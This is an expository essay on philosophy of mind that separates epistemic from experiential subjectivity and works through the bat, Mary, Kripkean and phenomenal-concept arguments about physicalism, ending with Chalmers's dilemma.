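# Epistemic and Experiential Conceptions of Subjectivity, and What Each Means for Physicalism

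## The two conceptions of subjectivity and the physicalist claim

Subjectivity, in the philosophy of mind, is the feature of conscious experience that seems to set it apart from rocks, rivers and most other things that the physical sciences describe. Philosophers use the word in two senses, and the taste of coffee illustrates both. Suppose that Ana is drinking black coffee and that Ben has never tasted coffee or anything much like it. Ben can learn what the drink contains, which receptors on the tongue respond to it and what then happens in Ana's brain. He can learn that people call it bitter and find it closer to dark chocolate than to milk. But he still won't fully understand how it tastes until he tries some, and this limit on his understanding is one sense in which the taste is subjective. The taste is also subjective in that it exists for someone, namely Ana, and could not exist without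 anyone tasting it. This would be true even if Ben did not exist.

Ben's predicament is a case of epistemic (knowledge-related) subjectivity. Facts about an experience are subjective in this sense if only someone able to have that kind of experience can fully understand them. The fact that the taste exists for Ana is a case of experiential subjectivity, which means that an experience always exists for a subject who undergoes it. The names vary, but the distinction is established. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004), the philosopher Robert Van Gulick describes an "epistemic form of subjectivity", which concerns apparent limits on what anyone can know or understand about experience. He separately discusses the point that experiences are always states of some self or subject, and compares an experience without a subject to ocean waves without a sea. His *Consciousness,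 Subjective Facts, and Physicalism* (2024) makes the distinction explicit. After discussing facts that are subjective in the epistemic sense, he turns to "another respect in which consciousness is subjective", namely that an experience can exist only if some subject has it. The philosopher Galen Strawson calls this the subject thesis.

Both features seem hard to reconcile with physicalism, the thesis that everything that exists is either physical or determined by the physical. We should state each conception carefully before turning to that thesis.

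The words "able" and "fully" both matter in the definition of epistemic subjectivity. Ben is able to taste coffee but has not yet done so, and a single cup would give him the understanding he lacks. No cup would help a person with no sense of taste. Being able to have an experience is therefore necessary for fully understanding it, though Ben's case shows that it may not be enough. The definition says "fully" because Ben already has a partial understanding. He knows that coffee has a taste, that Ana likes it and roughly how it compares with other tastes, but he does not know what it is like to taste it.

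In *Can There Be Subjective Facts?*, McGinn argues that only conceptions of facts, meaning thoughts and ideas about them, can be subjective or objective, not the facts themselves. The definition above is partly compatible with this view, since it identifies subjective facts by who can understand them. But it conflicts with his further claim that an objective conception of everything about consciousness must be possible, even if humans never form one. If McGinn is right about that, Ben's difficulty comes from the concepts available to him, and outsiders could in principle understand the taste of coffee.

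### A type of point of view and a particular subject

People often conflate the two conceptions, partly because both have a source in the same essay. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024; first published 1974) holds that a creature is conscious exactly when being that creature is like something for it. His phrase is "something it is like for the organism", and the words "for the organism" suggest experiential subjectivity. His argument about physicalism, which uses the bat as its main example, relies on a claim about understanding. He writes that every subjective phenomenon "is essentially connected with a single point of view", and that a physical theory seems bound to abandon that point of view.

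The word "single" is misleading here because readers could easily take it to mean the point of view of one individual. Nagel later says that the point of view he has in mind "is a type", which many creatures can share. Suppose that Clara drinks as much coffee as Ana does. Clara can understand what Ana's coffee tastes like to her, and can describe it to a third drinker. Nagel even allows that facts about experience are in one sense objective, because one person can know what another's experience is like. They remain subjective in his sense because only someone sufficiently similar to Ana can know what her experience is like.

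Experiential subjectivity is about the particular subject who has an experience. If Clara drinks from the same pot as Ana, and the coffee tastes exactly the same to her, there are two tastings, one that exists for Ana and one that exists for Clara. Being like Ana is enough for Clara to understand Ana's experience, but however alike they become, Ana's tasting does not become Clara's.

Understanding also comes in degrees. Nagel thinks that the more another creature differs from us, the less we can expect to succeed in taking up its point of view. He applies this to people too, saying that he cannot access the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth, and that this person presumably cannot access his. Whether an experience belongs to someone does not seem to come in degrees in the same way. One possible complication is that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that organisms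 differ in how far they amount to a unified self, and so perhaps in how sharply their experience centres on one. But that would be a difference in the sort of subject there is, and would not make Ana's taste partly Clara's.

### Privileged access and Searle's vocabulary

Two other ideas are easily confused with these. One is privileged access, the special way in which people know their own minds. Ana can tell that she is tasting something bitter without looking in a mirror or drawing an inference, while Clara has to rely on what Ana says or on Ana's expression. Philosophers have made stronger and weaker claims about this access, which *Phenomenally Mine* (Howell and Thompson, 2016) sets out. A person might automatically know about their own experiences, be infallible about them, or simply be better placed than anyone else to know about them.

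None of these amounts to epistemic subjectivity, and Nagel says explicitly that the "alleged privacy of experience to its possessor" is not his topic. Privileged access is a matter of knowing which experience someone is having, while epistemic subjectivity is a matter of understanding what that kind of experience is like. Clara lacks Ana's access but still understands the taste. If Ben could use a brain scanner to find out at every moment exactly which taste Ana was having, Ana would lose most of her advantage over him in knowing her own mind, but he would be no closer to understanding the taste of coffee.

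Privileged access also differs from experiential subjectivity. Howell and Thompson point out that many creatures can feel pain but are too unsophisticated to form beliefs about their own consciousness. A dog's pain exists for the dog whether or not the dog knows anything about its mental states. They add that even when a person has special access to an experience, it does not follow that the access is part of how the experience feels.

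The other source of confusion is terminology. The American philosopher John Searle (2014), in *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, states that "ontological subjectivity does not preclude epistemic objectivity". For Searle, a judgement is epistemically subjective if its truth depends on people's attitudes, as with "coffee is nicer than tea". Something is ontologically subjective if it exists only while a subject experiences it, as a taste or a pain does. The blogger jdowd (2011), commenting on Searle, says that ontological subjectivity is a property of entities and epistemic subjectivity a property of claims. A claim about something ontologically subjective can therefore be epistemically objective. For example, "Ana is tasting coffee" is about an experience, but it is true or false whatever anyone feels about it.

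Searle's ontological subjectivity is closely related to experiential subjectivity, but his epistemic subjectivity has almost nothing to do with the limit on Ben. How coffee tastes to Ana is not a matter of opinion, since Ben could guess and be wrong. Searle's slogan also doesn't answer Nagel. Scientists may well be able to make true and impartial claims about Ana's experience, but whether Ben could fully understand what those claims are about would remain an open question. From here on, "epistemic subjectivity" never has Searle's meaning.

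### What physicalists claim

Physicalism, as roughly stated above, holds that the physical fixes everything else. Philosophers usually make "fixes" precise with supervenience. Facts of kind A supervene on facts of kind B when there could be no difference in A without some difference in B. List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, borrows an illustration from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix printer prints a triangle by putting dots on paper. Once the dots are in place, so is the triangle, and nobody could get a circle instead without changing some dots. According to physicalists, facts about experience depend on physical facts in the same way, so once every particle of Ana, her cup and the rest of the world is in place, the taste of the coffee is too.

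The "could" in this definition is strong. Dualists hold that experience is something over and above the physical, but they can accept that, as things actually are, two people with identical brains in identical surroundings would taste the same thing. They may think that laws of nature tie experiences to brains, but they deny that the tie had to hold. A physicalist of List's kind holds that a difference in what they taste, with no physical difference, would be impossible under any laws of nature.

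List sets aside several stronger theses that are also called physicalism. These include the thesis that every fact is a physical fact, and the thesis that physical facts ground all others, meaning that they explain the others or are in some way more fundamental. He starts from supervenience because practically all physicalists accept it, so an argument that refutes it also refutes the stronger versions. That is clearly the right choice for a critic, but it has a drawback for a defender, who could prove that experience cannot vary independently of the physical and still be unable to explain why, or how coffee comes to taste of anything. List also leaves open what "physical" means. It might cover whatever the best physical theories refer to, or the intrinsic properties of things that are physical if anything is.

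Physicalists disagree about how close the link between mind and matter is. Reductive physicalists think that mental properties will turn out to be physical or functional properties, where a functional property is a matter of what a state does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* illustrates this kind of discovery with the gene. Biologists worked out what genes do, found that stretches of DNA do it, and concluded that genes are stretches of DNA. Non-reductive physicalists accept that the mental supervenes on the physical but deny that anyone can translate or define it away in physical terms. Van Gulick, a non-reductive physicalist, compares the mental to economics. Every economic event takes place in some physical form, but nobody should use physics to understand a market. A few physicalists, the eliminativists, deny that some or all of the mental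 properties in dispute exist.

The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like to have it. Qualitative character is the part of phenomenal character that differs between experiences, such as the bitterness of coffee or the reddishness of seeing red. Some philosophers believe that phenomenal character has another part, called for-me-ness, which is common to everything a subject experiences. Many authors use "phenomenal character" to mean only qualitative character.

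In this literature, a zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a conscious being that has no experience. Zombie Ana would drink the coffee, wince and say "bitter", but she would not experience the taste. The explanatory gap, a term from the philosopher Joseph Levine, is the apparent failure of physical accounts to explain why a physical state feels as it does, or feels like anything. If zombies are possible, experience can differ without any physical difference, so supervenience fails and physicalism is false. An explanatory gap does not by itself imply that physicalism is false. List describes it, on the physicalists' behalf, as a gap in our understanding of the world, which need not be a gap in the world.

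Professional philosophers lean towards physicalism but are far from agreeing on it. PhilPapers invited academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take its 2020 survey, and just under a quarter completed it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 51.9% of the 1,733 who answered the question about the mind accepted or leaned towards physicalism, and 32.1% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism. Of the 1,610 who answered the question about zombies, 36.5% thought them conceivable but not possible, 24.4% thought them possible, and 16.4% thought them inconceivable.

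The survey also asked whether there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, David Chalmers's name for the problem of explaining why any physical state is conscious. Of 998 respondents, 62.4% said yes. Fewer people answered this question than the one about physicalism, so the comparison is rough, but if they were typical of the larger group, at least one philosopher in seven is a physicalist who believes in the hard problem. These physicalists think the problem is real, and that either it has a physicalist solution or physicalism can be true without one.

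Suppose a physicalist shows that fully understanding the taste of coffee requires a special concept, and that people can acquire this concept only by tasting coffee. That would explain why Ben can't fully understand the taste through chemistry and neuroscience alone, without adding anything non-physical to the world. But the explanation takes for granted that there is a subject for whom coffee tastes of something, so it doesn't answer a critic who wants to know how a brain could give rise to such a subject.

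Conversely, a theory might explain what it takes for a physical system to be a subject, and so why there is somebody there when Ana drinks coffee and nobody there when the coffee machine runs. Ben could understand that theory completely and still not know how coffee tastes, and the physicalist would still have to explain why. Van Gulick offers separate proposals for the two problems. He first argues that physicalism can accommodate facts that outsiders cannot fully understand. He then concedes that rebutting objections "does not in itself provide a positive explanation", and makes a more speculative suggestion about how a brain could come to be a subject.

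## Arguments against physicalism from limits on what outsiders can know

Two well-known arguments against physicalism start from cases like Ben's, in which someone knows the science of an experience but not what it is like. Nagel uses a bat, and the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, uses a scientist named Mary. To refute physicalism, each argument must also show that what outsiders cannot know or work out is not physical, and most of the dispute is about this step.

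### Nagel's bat

Nagel chose bats because nearly everyone agrees that they have experiences, although they perceive the world mainly by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. There is something it is like to be a bat.
2. Only a creature with a bat-like point of view can fully understand what it is like.
3. Creatures with very different points of view can all understand the physical facts about bats, including how bats' brains process echoes.
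4. Scientists reach a physical account of something by relying less and less on the point of view from which they first encountered it.
5. So a physical account of bats seems bound to leave out what it is like to be one.

Nagel supports the claim about bat-like points of view by appealing to the limits of imagination. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic, but this gives only an idea of what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does. We can say in general terms that bats perceive objects ahead of them in three dimensions and feel some kind of hunger and pain, but that is only an outline. Nagel thinks we can't even form an idea of the bat's experience except to the extent that we can take up its point of view. This goes further than the familiar point that nobody can be sure what goes on in another mind. He allows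 that we might partly take up the bat's point of view. Some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and anyone who knew what that was like might get a rough idea of what a bat's sonar is like.

A limit of this kind does not by itself prevent a reduction. Nagel imagines a Martian scientist without vision, who could never understand how lightning looks to us but could understand what lightning is, because there is more to lightning than its look. Similarly, when physicists identified sound with waves in the air, they set aside how sound seems to a listener and kept the waves. With experience, there seems to be nothing to keep. If we set aside how sonar seems to the bat, we set aside what we wanted to explain. This is the strongest part of the argument, and it would stand even if people had much better imaginations.

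### What Nagel concluded

In Van Gulick's condensed version of the argument, physical facts are objective and facts about experience are subjective, so facts about experience are not physical. He presents this as Nagel's case against physicalism, but Nagel did not go that far in 1974. "It would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism must be false," Nagel wrote. He thought nobody could yet understand physicalism. An early Greek philosopher who heard that matter is energy would have had a similar difficulty, since he would have known what "is" means but had no idea how the statement could be true.

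Nagel even thought there might be evidence for physicalism. Suppose someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. That person would have reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, without understanding how. We may have the same sort of reason to believe that sensations are physical processes. The essay ends with a proposal for an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experience to creatures that cannot have it. Nagel hoped it could convey some of the structure of seeing to a person blind from birth, though he expected it to leave something out.

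Nagel has since become firmer in opposing physicalism. In the preface to the 2024 edition, he counts himself among those who think the physical sciences describe nature incompletely. He also corrects readers who think he placed consciousness entirely outside science. He thinks science must expand beyond theories of an external world based on shared observation.

Nagel has not become a dualist, however. In his 2023 address to the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, printed in the same book, he suggests that thirst and the brain state that goes with it are two aspects of a single thing, for which we do not yet have a concept. Neither aspect could exist without the other, so zombies would be impossible. They would seem possible only because our concepts of mind and body are incomplete. Nagel calls this "pure speculation". If scientists could explain everything a thirsty animal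 does equally well in purely physical terms, he thinks there would be no good reason to prefer his view to one on which experience is a separate by-product of the brain.

### Two meanings of "point of view"

Nagel's bat argument is about epistemic subjectivity, although he introduces his subject in experiential terms. He uses the words "for the organism" and explains in a note that "what it is like" means "how it is for the subject himself". The "single point of view" he then discusses is a type, and he uses it to determine who can understand what.

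Nagel asks what would remain of the bat's experience "if one removed the viewpoint of the bat". On the experiential reading, this means removing the bat for whom the experience exists, so no experience remains. The question can also be read epistemically, as asking what happens if we describe the experience only in terms that other species can follow. That makes our description worse but doesn't change the bat's experience.

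Hoerl (2015), in *Writing on the Page of Consciousness*, also distinguishes an individual's point of view from a type of point of view, and suspects Nagel of moving from one to the other. He thinks comparing species makes it easy to forget that experience is subjective primarily because it always has an individual subject. He allows that Nagel may have meant types throughout, but doubts that readers will first take "point of view" that way. Ana and Clara illustrate the distinction, since they share a type of point of view but each has her own experience.

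The bat argument would work just as well without the words "for the organism", so the ambiguity doesn't ruin it. But this also means the argument has no bearing on the question those words raise, which is how a brain could come to have a subject.

### Jackson's Mary

Jackson wanted an argument that would persuade people who didn't already share his intuitions. He begins with an imaginary man, Fred, who consistently sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. The two colours are as different to Fred as yellow and blue. Jackson thinks we could know everything about Fred's eyes, brain and behaviour without knowing what the extra colour is like.

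Mary makes the same point with ordinary colours. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned all the physical facts about colour vision from a black-and-white television. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, gives the argument in this form:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
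2. At that point there is still something about other people that she does not know, because she learns it when she gets out.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physicalist's account leaves out.

The claim that Mary learns something about other people is important, because physicalists can agree that her own experience of red is new and that there were no facts about it for her to know beforehand. But other people were already seeing red while she was studying them. When she sees a tomato herself, she realises that their experiences had a feature she knew nothing about.

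Jackson adds that Mary's powers of imagination are irrelevant. Perhaps she could have imagined red in her room, but she did not know what seeing it was like, and he holds that she would have known if physicalism were true. Nor was her ignorance due to poor logic, since she won't say on her release that she could have worked it all out beforehand. This point also helps answer an objection that List reports, that the route from physical facts to psychological ones may be too complex for any human to follow. However well Mary reasons, it still seems that she would learn something.

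Mary is more like Ben than like a human thinking about bats, because she is able to see colours but hasn't done so. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, mentions a variant in which she is colour-blind. He points to a real counterpart, the Norwegian scientist Knut Nordby, who studied the physiology of colour vision although his own retinas lacked cones, the cells that colour vision requires.

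Jackson insists that his argument differs from Nagel's. Fred knows that he himself is seeing the extra colour, and nobody else can know this in the way he does. Jackson thinks that physicalists and their opponents should both accept this. He objects that we are ignorant of a property of Fred's experience, which we could come to know without becoming Fred. He therefore separates epistemic subjectivity from anything to do with being a particular subject, more carefully than Nagel did. But he is a little unfair to Nagel. He takes Nagel to be concerned partly with knowledge that only one individual could have, but Nagel meant a type of point of view, not a particular individual's.

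The two arguments share a premise. Mary can learn all the physical facts in her room only if understanding them does not require seeing colours, which is an instance of Nagel's claim that physical facts are open to many points of view. Jackson's reply to the philosopher Paul Churchland depends on this premise. Churchland objected that the Mary argument would refute dualism too, since lectures on non-physical properties would leave her just as ignorant of red. Jackson answered that such lectures could not tell her everything about those properties, whereas a black-and-white television could teach her everything in the physicalist's account. This reply fails if a person can grasp some physical facts only by seeing red, because Mary would not then have known all the physical facts. Robert Howell avoids the problem by restating the case in terms of objective knowledge.

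### Jackson's change of mind

Jackson gave up the argument in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. He had held that qualia, the qualities of experience, have no effect on the physical world, which has the awkward consequence that the hurtfulness of a pain never makes anyone cry out. In an interview with Garvey (2011), *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, he called his old defence of this position "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense".

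In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson assumes that Mary comes to know what red is like through purely physical causes, and that our opinions should not go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. He concludes that Mary has no good reason to think she has learned about anything non-physical. A dualist who believes that experience affects the brain would reject the first assumption, but Jackson dismisses that kind of dualism in a single sentence.

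This reasoning suggests that the Mary argument fails but does not show where it goes wrong. In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson says that he has "capitulated" and rejects the premise that Mary learns a new fact. He argues that when people see red, their experience represents things as being a certain way, and they mistake this for acquaintance with a special property. He now believes that Mary could in principle have deduced everything about seeing red.

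He still held, as he had when he was a dualist, that if physicalism is true, someone with complete physical knowledge could in principle work out everything else, including the facts about experience. Many physicalists deny this.

### From a gap in knowledge to a gap in reality

Chalmers gives the general form of such arguments. The first premise is that there is an epistemic gap between physical truths and truths about experience, since nobody could deduce the truths about experience from the physical ones. The second is that such a gap implies a gap in reality. List takes the second premise to be that if a fact supervenes on the physical facts, someone could, at least in principle, know it from those facts.

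The step is easy to miss in Van Gulick's condensed version of the bat argument because it is hidden in the premise that physical facts are objective. That premise is plausible for facts that physicists can state. But physicalists also believe in other facts, which the physical facts fix, and outsiders might be unable to understand some of them. Nagel says in a note that whatever else the physical may be, "it has to be objective". If we use "physical" that way, facts about bat experience cannot count as physical, but they could still supervene on physical facts, so physicalism in List's sense would survive.

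Jackson argues that if complete physical knowledge is not complete knowledge of our world, physicalism is false of it. Our world must then differ from a physically identical world about which such knowledge would be complete, and that difference cannot be physical. But this assumes that the second world is possible. A physicalist can reply that the physical facts necessitate the same experiences wherever they hold. Every physical duplicate of our world would then also contain people who see red and a Mary who doesn't know what seeing red is like, so complete physical knowledge would not be complete knowledge there either.

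### Water, heat and pain

The physicalist's reply requires a connection that must hold but that nobody can discover by reasoning alone. Philosophers call such connections a posteriori necessities, and usually cite Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) for the idea that they exist. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, but water could not have been anything else, because "water" and "H2O" refer to the same substance, and nothing could fail to be itself. Someone who imagines water turning out not to be H2O is imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water.

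Some true statements of the form "X is Y" are not like this. Benjamin Franklin was the inventor of bifocals, but he might never have invented them. "The inventor of bifocals" could have described somebody else or nobody, whereas "water" refers to the same substance whatever situation we imagine.

If seeing red is related to some brain state as water is to H2O, Mary's ignorance does not threaten physicalism. In that case, she could not deduce what red is like from what she knows about brains, but the experience still could not have differed without a physical difference. Chalmers uses the term "type-B" materialists for physicalists who accept that there is a gap in knowledge that cannot be closed but deny that there is a gap in reality. In his later work, Jackson denies that any such gap in knowledge exists, while Nagel hoped in 1974 that new concepts might one day close it.

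Opponents answer that experience is a different case, partly because Mary could work out in her room that water is H2O. She knows that water is whatever fills the rivers and falls as rain, and she knows from the physical facts that H2O does so. Jackson, even as a physicalist, makes a similar point about the temperature of a gas. We know from the concept of temperature roughly what temperature does, scientists discover that the average energy of moving molecules does it, and we conclude that this is what temperature is. Without the conceptual premise, Jackson argues, we would have no more reason to accept the identity than to say that gases have no temperature at all. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker dispute his claim that the premise must be knowable without evidence. But if Jackson is right, "water is H2O" is not the kind of truth type-B physicalists need, one that nobody could deduce even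 from all the physical facts.

Kripke himself gives another reason for treating experience differently. Heat is molecular motion, yet it seems that there could be molecular motion without heat. He explains that molecules could move without anyone having the sensation of heat, and that we confuse this with molecular motion without heat itself, which is impossible. Suppose that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever physical process is supposed to be pain. It seems that this stimulation could also occur without pain, but the same explanation isn't available. If nobody feels the stimulation as pain, there is no pain, because pain, unlike heat, does not exist apart from how it feels.

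Kripke imagines God creating the world. Once God has made the molecules move, there is heat, and God only has to add creatures that can feel it. But after making C-fibres fire, God would apparently still have to make the firing hurt, since it could instead have tickled or felt like nothing. If that is right, pain and the firing of C-fibres are different things.

Kripke admits that this does not prove that physicalists have no reply, and Nagel suggests one in a note. We imagine a pain by putting ourselves in a state that resembles pain, but we imagine a brain state by putting ourselves in a state that resembles seeing one. We could always do either without the other, so pain would seem separable from the brain even if it were not. This is a good answer to Kripke, since it explains the illusion without separating pain from how it feels. It would not help Mary, though, and Nagel says that without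 further explanation he finds it incomprehensible that a brain state should necessarily feel a certain way.

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers thinks that anti-physicalists can reach a conclusion about reality if they argue first from what we can know or conceive to what is possible, and then to what exists. Type-B physicalists reject the first step. They have to defend a necessary connection between physical processes and experience that no amount of physical knowledge would reveal, and familiar cases such as water and heat may not provide a parallel. This is a real problem for their view, but it would be less serious if it arose from our concepts. If people normally get their concepts of experiences by having those experiences, it would not be surprising that Mary couldn't derive what red is like from physics, even if seeing red is a physical process.

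## Physicalist replies based on concepts, representations and abilities

Physicalists who attribute Mary's limitation to the way people come to know experiences disagree about what happens when she first sees a ripe tomato. On one account, she gains a skill. On another, she gains a new way of thinking about something she already knew. On a third, she learns a new physical fact.

### Abilities instead of facts

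David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow hold that Mary gains know-how. According to their ability hypothesis, knowing what it is like to see red consists in being able to remember and imagine seeing it. Mary can do neither in her room. Seeing the tomato gives her both abilities, which lectures could not have done, just as they could not teach a child to balance on a bicycle. On this view, she learns no new facts, so the Mary argument is wrong to count her new abilities as new information.

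Mandik (2001), in *Mental representation and the subjectivity of consciousness*, relays a forceful objection from Michael Tye. People can see finer differences between shades than they can remember. Suppose Mary looks at a paint chip in red 35 and, while looking, knows what it is like to see that shade. A minute later she may be unable to pick it out from its neighbours or imagine precisely that shade. So she had the knowledge without the abilities. A defender could appeal to something she can do only while looking, such as telling the chip from the one beside it, but a paint-sorting machine can do that too.

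Jackson, while he still opposed physicalism, raised a different objection to the ability hypothesis. After her release, Mary may start to doubt whether other people's experiences of red are like her own, and then decide that they are. Her abilities stay the same while she changes her mind, so she seems to be wondering about a fact. The ability hypothesis has no good answer to this. Mary surely gains the abilities, but it is hard to believe she gains nothing else.

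### Lycan's inner channel

A more popular reply is that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Someone may know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and be surprised to hear that Samuel Clemens wrote it, although Twain and Clemens are the same man.

William Lycan explains this by treating experiences as representations. When Ana sees a red fire engine six feet away, a state of her nervous system represents the engine as red and six feet away, though nothing in her head is either. When she introspects, a further state represents the first one. Mendelovici, in *Three Perspectives on Perspective*, describes this further state as a higher-order perception, a kind of inner sense. Ana's inner sense is connected only to her own states. Ben may form an inner representation with the same structure, but it will be about his states, just as "my leg hurts" is about his leg when he says it.

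On this account, when Mary sees the tomato, her visual system enters a state it has never been in before, and she picks out that state through inner sense as "this". She can now think, "This is what it is like to see red." She could already refer to the same kind of state in the language of neuroscience, but she had no such state of her own to point to. Mandik compares her to a visitor who knows his address but cannot have the true thought "Pete Mandik lives here" until reaching the house.

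Lycan had high hopes for this approach. In a passage that Mendelovici quotes, he wrote that he did not think there would be "any 'problem of consciousness' left" once philosophers understood representation itself.

One of Mandik's two objections is that Mary can't be acquiring a new way of representing things, because she knows all the physical facts, which should include the facts about how people represent things. But this doesn't follow. She could know that other people point inwardly at their states without being able to do the same herself, just as anyone can know what Mandik means when he says "here" at home without being there.

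His better objection is that the knowledge Mary lacked does not vary from person to person, as the reference of "this" and "my" does. If she and her colleague Cheri had exactly similar experiences, each would know what it was like to be the other, although each one's inner "this" would refer to her own state. Lycan's mechanism seems better suited to explaining privileged access than epistemic subjectivity.

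Lycan's defenders could reply that an inner "this" can refer to a type, as "this shade" does when somebody holds up a paint chip. But *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers 2006) suggests that Mary learns more than which state "this" refers to. Suppose that Ana wakes up in hospital and doesn't know who she is. Nobody else with complete objective knowledge could share her ignorance, because it exists only from her position. Mary's ignorance doesn't depend on position in this way, since other people could know all the physical facts and still not know what it is like for her to see a tomato, whoever and wherever they were.

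### Mandik's pictures

Mandik looks to pictures for a kind of perspective that many individuals can share. A photograph of a face shows whether the camera was in front of it or to one side, because part of what the photograph represents is a relation between the face and a viewer. The viewer need not be anyone in particular. A drawing of a model of car may show the front and not the back, without depicting an individual car or placing the viewer on a particular street. Mandik calls a mental representation perspectival if and only if its content includes relations between the subject and the thing represented.

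Mandik thinks many brain states fit this definition. In experiments by the psychologist Roger Shepard and his colleagues, people judged whether two pictured objects were the same or mirror images, and took longer when the angle between the objects was greater. Shepard's group concluded that people were rotating mental images, and Mandik adds that such an image shows the object from some angle at every stage. He extends the idea to temperature. After someone holds one hand in ice and the other in hot water, a bucket of tepid water feels hot to the chilled hand and much cooler to the other. The philosopher Kathleen Akins argues that temperature receptors therefore do not represent temperatures at all. Mandik thinks they represent temperatures in relation to the body, as something closer to "too cold for me" than to "5 degrees Celsius".

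This doesn't yet explain why outsiders cannot understand an experience, since Ben has no trouble understanding that a bath is too cold for Ana. To explain that, Mandik borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which two spies tear a Jell-O box in half so that they can identify each other later. The torn edge is so complicated that the only practical way to detect its shape is with the other half. Mandik suggests that some physical properties might likewise interact in the right way only with human colour vision. He assumes that a sensory state represents a property by having the function of responding to it, so Mary could not represent such a property until she saw red.

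On Mandik's view, Mary learns a new physical fact when she is released. Before then she knew only the objective physical facts, and Mandik denies that these were all the physical facts. Unlike Lycan, he locates subjectivity in the experience itself and not in introspection, so there can be something it is like to be a bat even if bats never introspect.

Mandik needs a property that only certain experiences can represent, and it is difficult to find one. A spectrometer responds to the light from a tomato, and electrodes respond to the cells in Mary's visual system. The range of surfaces that look red to people may be an odd collection to a physicist, but an engineer could build a device to detect it. Mandik says that almost nothing more can be said about the property he has in mind, because only experiences of the right kind can represent it. His view is consistent, but he gives little reason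 to think that any such property exists.

### Concepts that recall or contain an experience

Many physicalists look for something unusual about phenomenal concepts, the concepts of experiences that people normally gain by having those experiences. Proponents of this "phenomenal concept strategy" try to show that the special nature of these concepts would produce an explanatory gap even in a wholly physical world. They usually also hope to explain in physical terms how people come to have such concepts.

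Brian Loar's version, which Chalmers treats as the classic statement, relies on recognition. A walker who knows no botany may learn to recognise a certain cactus as "one of those", while a botanist has a theoretical concept of the same plant. The walker's concept picks out the cactus by a further property, its appearance. Loar holds that phenomenal concepts involve no such further property, because the feel of an experience is both what the concept refers to and how the subject grasps it. He can therefore accept Kripke's point that pain does not exist apart from how it feels. On Loar's account, when Mary sees the tomato, she becomes able to recognise as "one of those" a brain state she had already read about.

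David Papineau originally proposed that a phenomenal concept works like quotation marks. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, he recalls giving it the form "the experience: —", where a present experience or an imagined copy fills the blank. On this account, Mary couldn't have the concept in her room because she had nothing to put in the blank. But he came to see a problem. After leaving the tomato behind, Mary can think, "I am not now having that experience, or imagining it." It seems this thought could be true, yet on the quotational account she could never think it truly, since thinking it would require her to have or imagine the experience.

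His revised account compares phenomenal concepts with people's concepts of things they have perceived. Someone who sees an unfamiliar bird in the garden stores a sensory template of it. Later sightings reactivate the template, and the person gradually attaches information to it, such as that the bird has a pleasant song. The concept refers to the same bird each time, unlike the word "that", whose reference can change with each use. If Mary's concept of seeing red is similar, her first sight of the tomato gives her a concept she can use again without having or imagining the experience each time.

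Katalin Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) stays closer to the quotational idea. She argues that when people apply a phenomenal concept to a present experience, the experience is literally part of the concept, and that this is why the concept refers to it. Different wiring in Ana's brain could have carried her concept of water, provided it was connected to water in the right way, but her concept of the taste of coffee, as she applies it while drinking, has to contain that taste. Thoughts about past experiences, or other people's, depend on these basic cases. After her release, Mary has a new experience that becomes part of her thoughts, and she uses it to think about a state whose neural description she already knew.

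This would explain why she couldn't have worked it out. Her new concept does not pick out the experience by describing what it does, so she has no description to match with her knowledge of the brain. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Carruthers and Veillet 2007) makes a similar point about zombies. However much physical or functional information people have, they can always think that all of it might be true and "this" feeling still be absent. If they can think this because their concepts of feelings have no built-in connection with physical concepts, the thought does not show whether the feeling is physical.

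Balog also tries to explain why we seem to know what experiences are really like, and not just how to label them. On her account, a thought that contains the taste of coffee presents the taste itself. She acknowledges that it doesn't present the taste as a physical state, but the taste could still be one. Joseph Levine objects that a state's physical presence inside a concept cannot explain its presence to the mind, because every thought contains physical states that the thinker knows nothing about. Balog can answer that experiences differ from these other states because there is something it is like to have them, but this answer uses consciousness to explain how the concept works. Kammerer, in *Conscious Experiences as Ultimate Seemings*, worries instead that most versions of the strategy make phenomenal concepts exceptional. Papineau's comparison with ordinary perceptual concepts is less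 open to that objection.

### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers thinks that no version of the strategy can work, whatever it says about the concepts. His argument uses three abbreviations. P is the complete physical truth about the world. C is the claim that people have whatever psychological feature the physicalist proposes, such as concepts that contain experiences. E describes our epistemic situation, which covers whether our beliefs about consciousness are true, whether they are justified and whether they tell us anything substantial. The argument is then:

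1. We can conceive of P without E.
2. If so, we can conceive either of P without C, or of C without E.
3. If we can conceive of P without C, then P does not explain C.
4. If we can conceive of C without E, then C does not explain E.
5. So either P does not explain C, or C does not explain E.

The second premise follows logically from the first. Anyone who conceives of a physical duplicate of our world in which E is false can ask whether C is true there, and either answer raises a problem. Premises 3 and 4 concern explanations that show why something had to be so, as chemistry does for the liquidity of water. Chalmers doesn't assume in this argument that whatever is conceivable is possible, so physicalists can't answer it simply by denying that zombies are possible.

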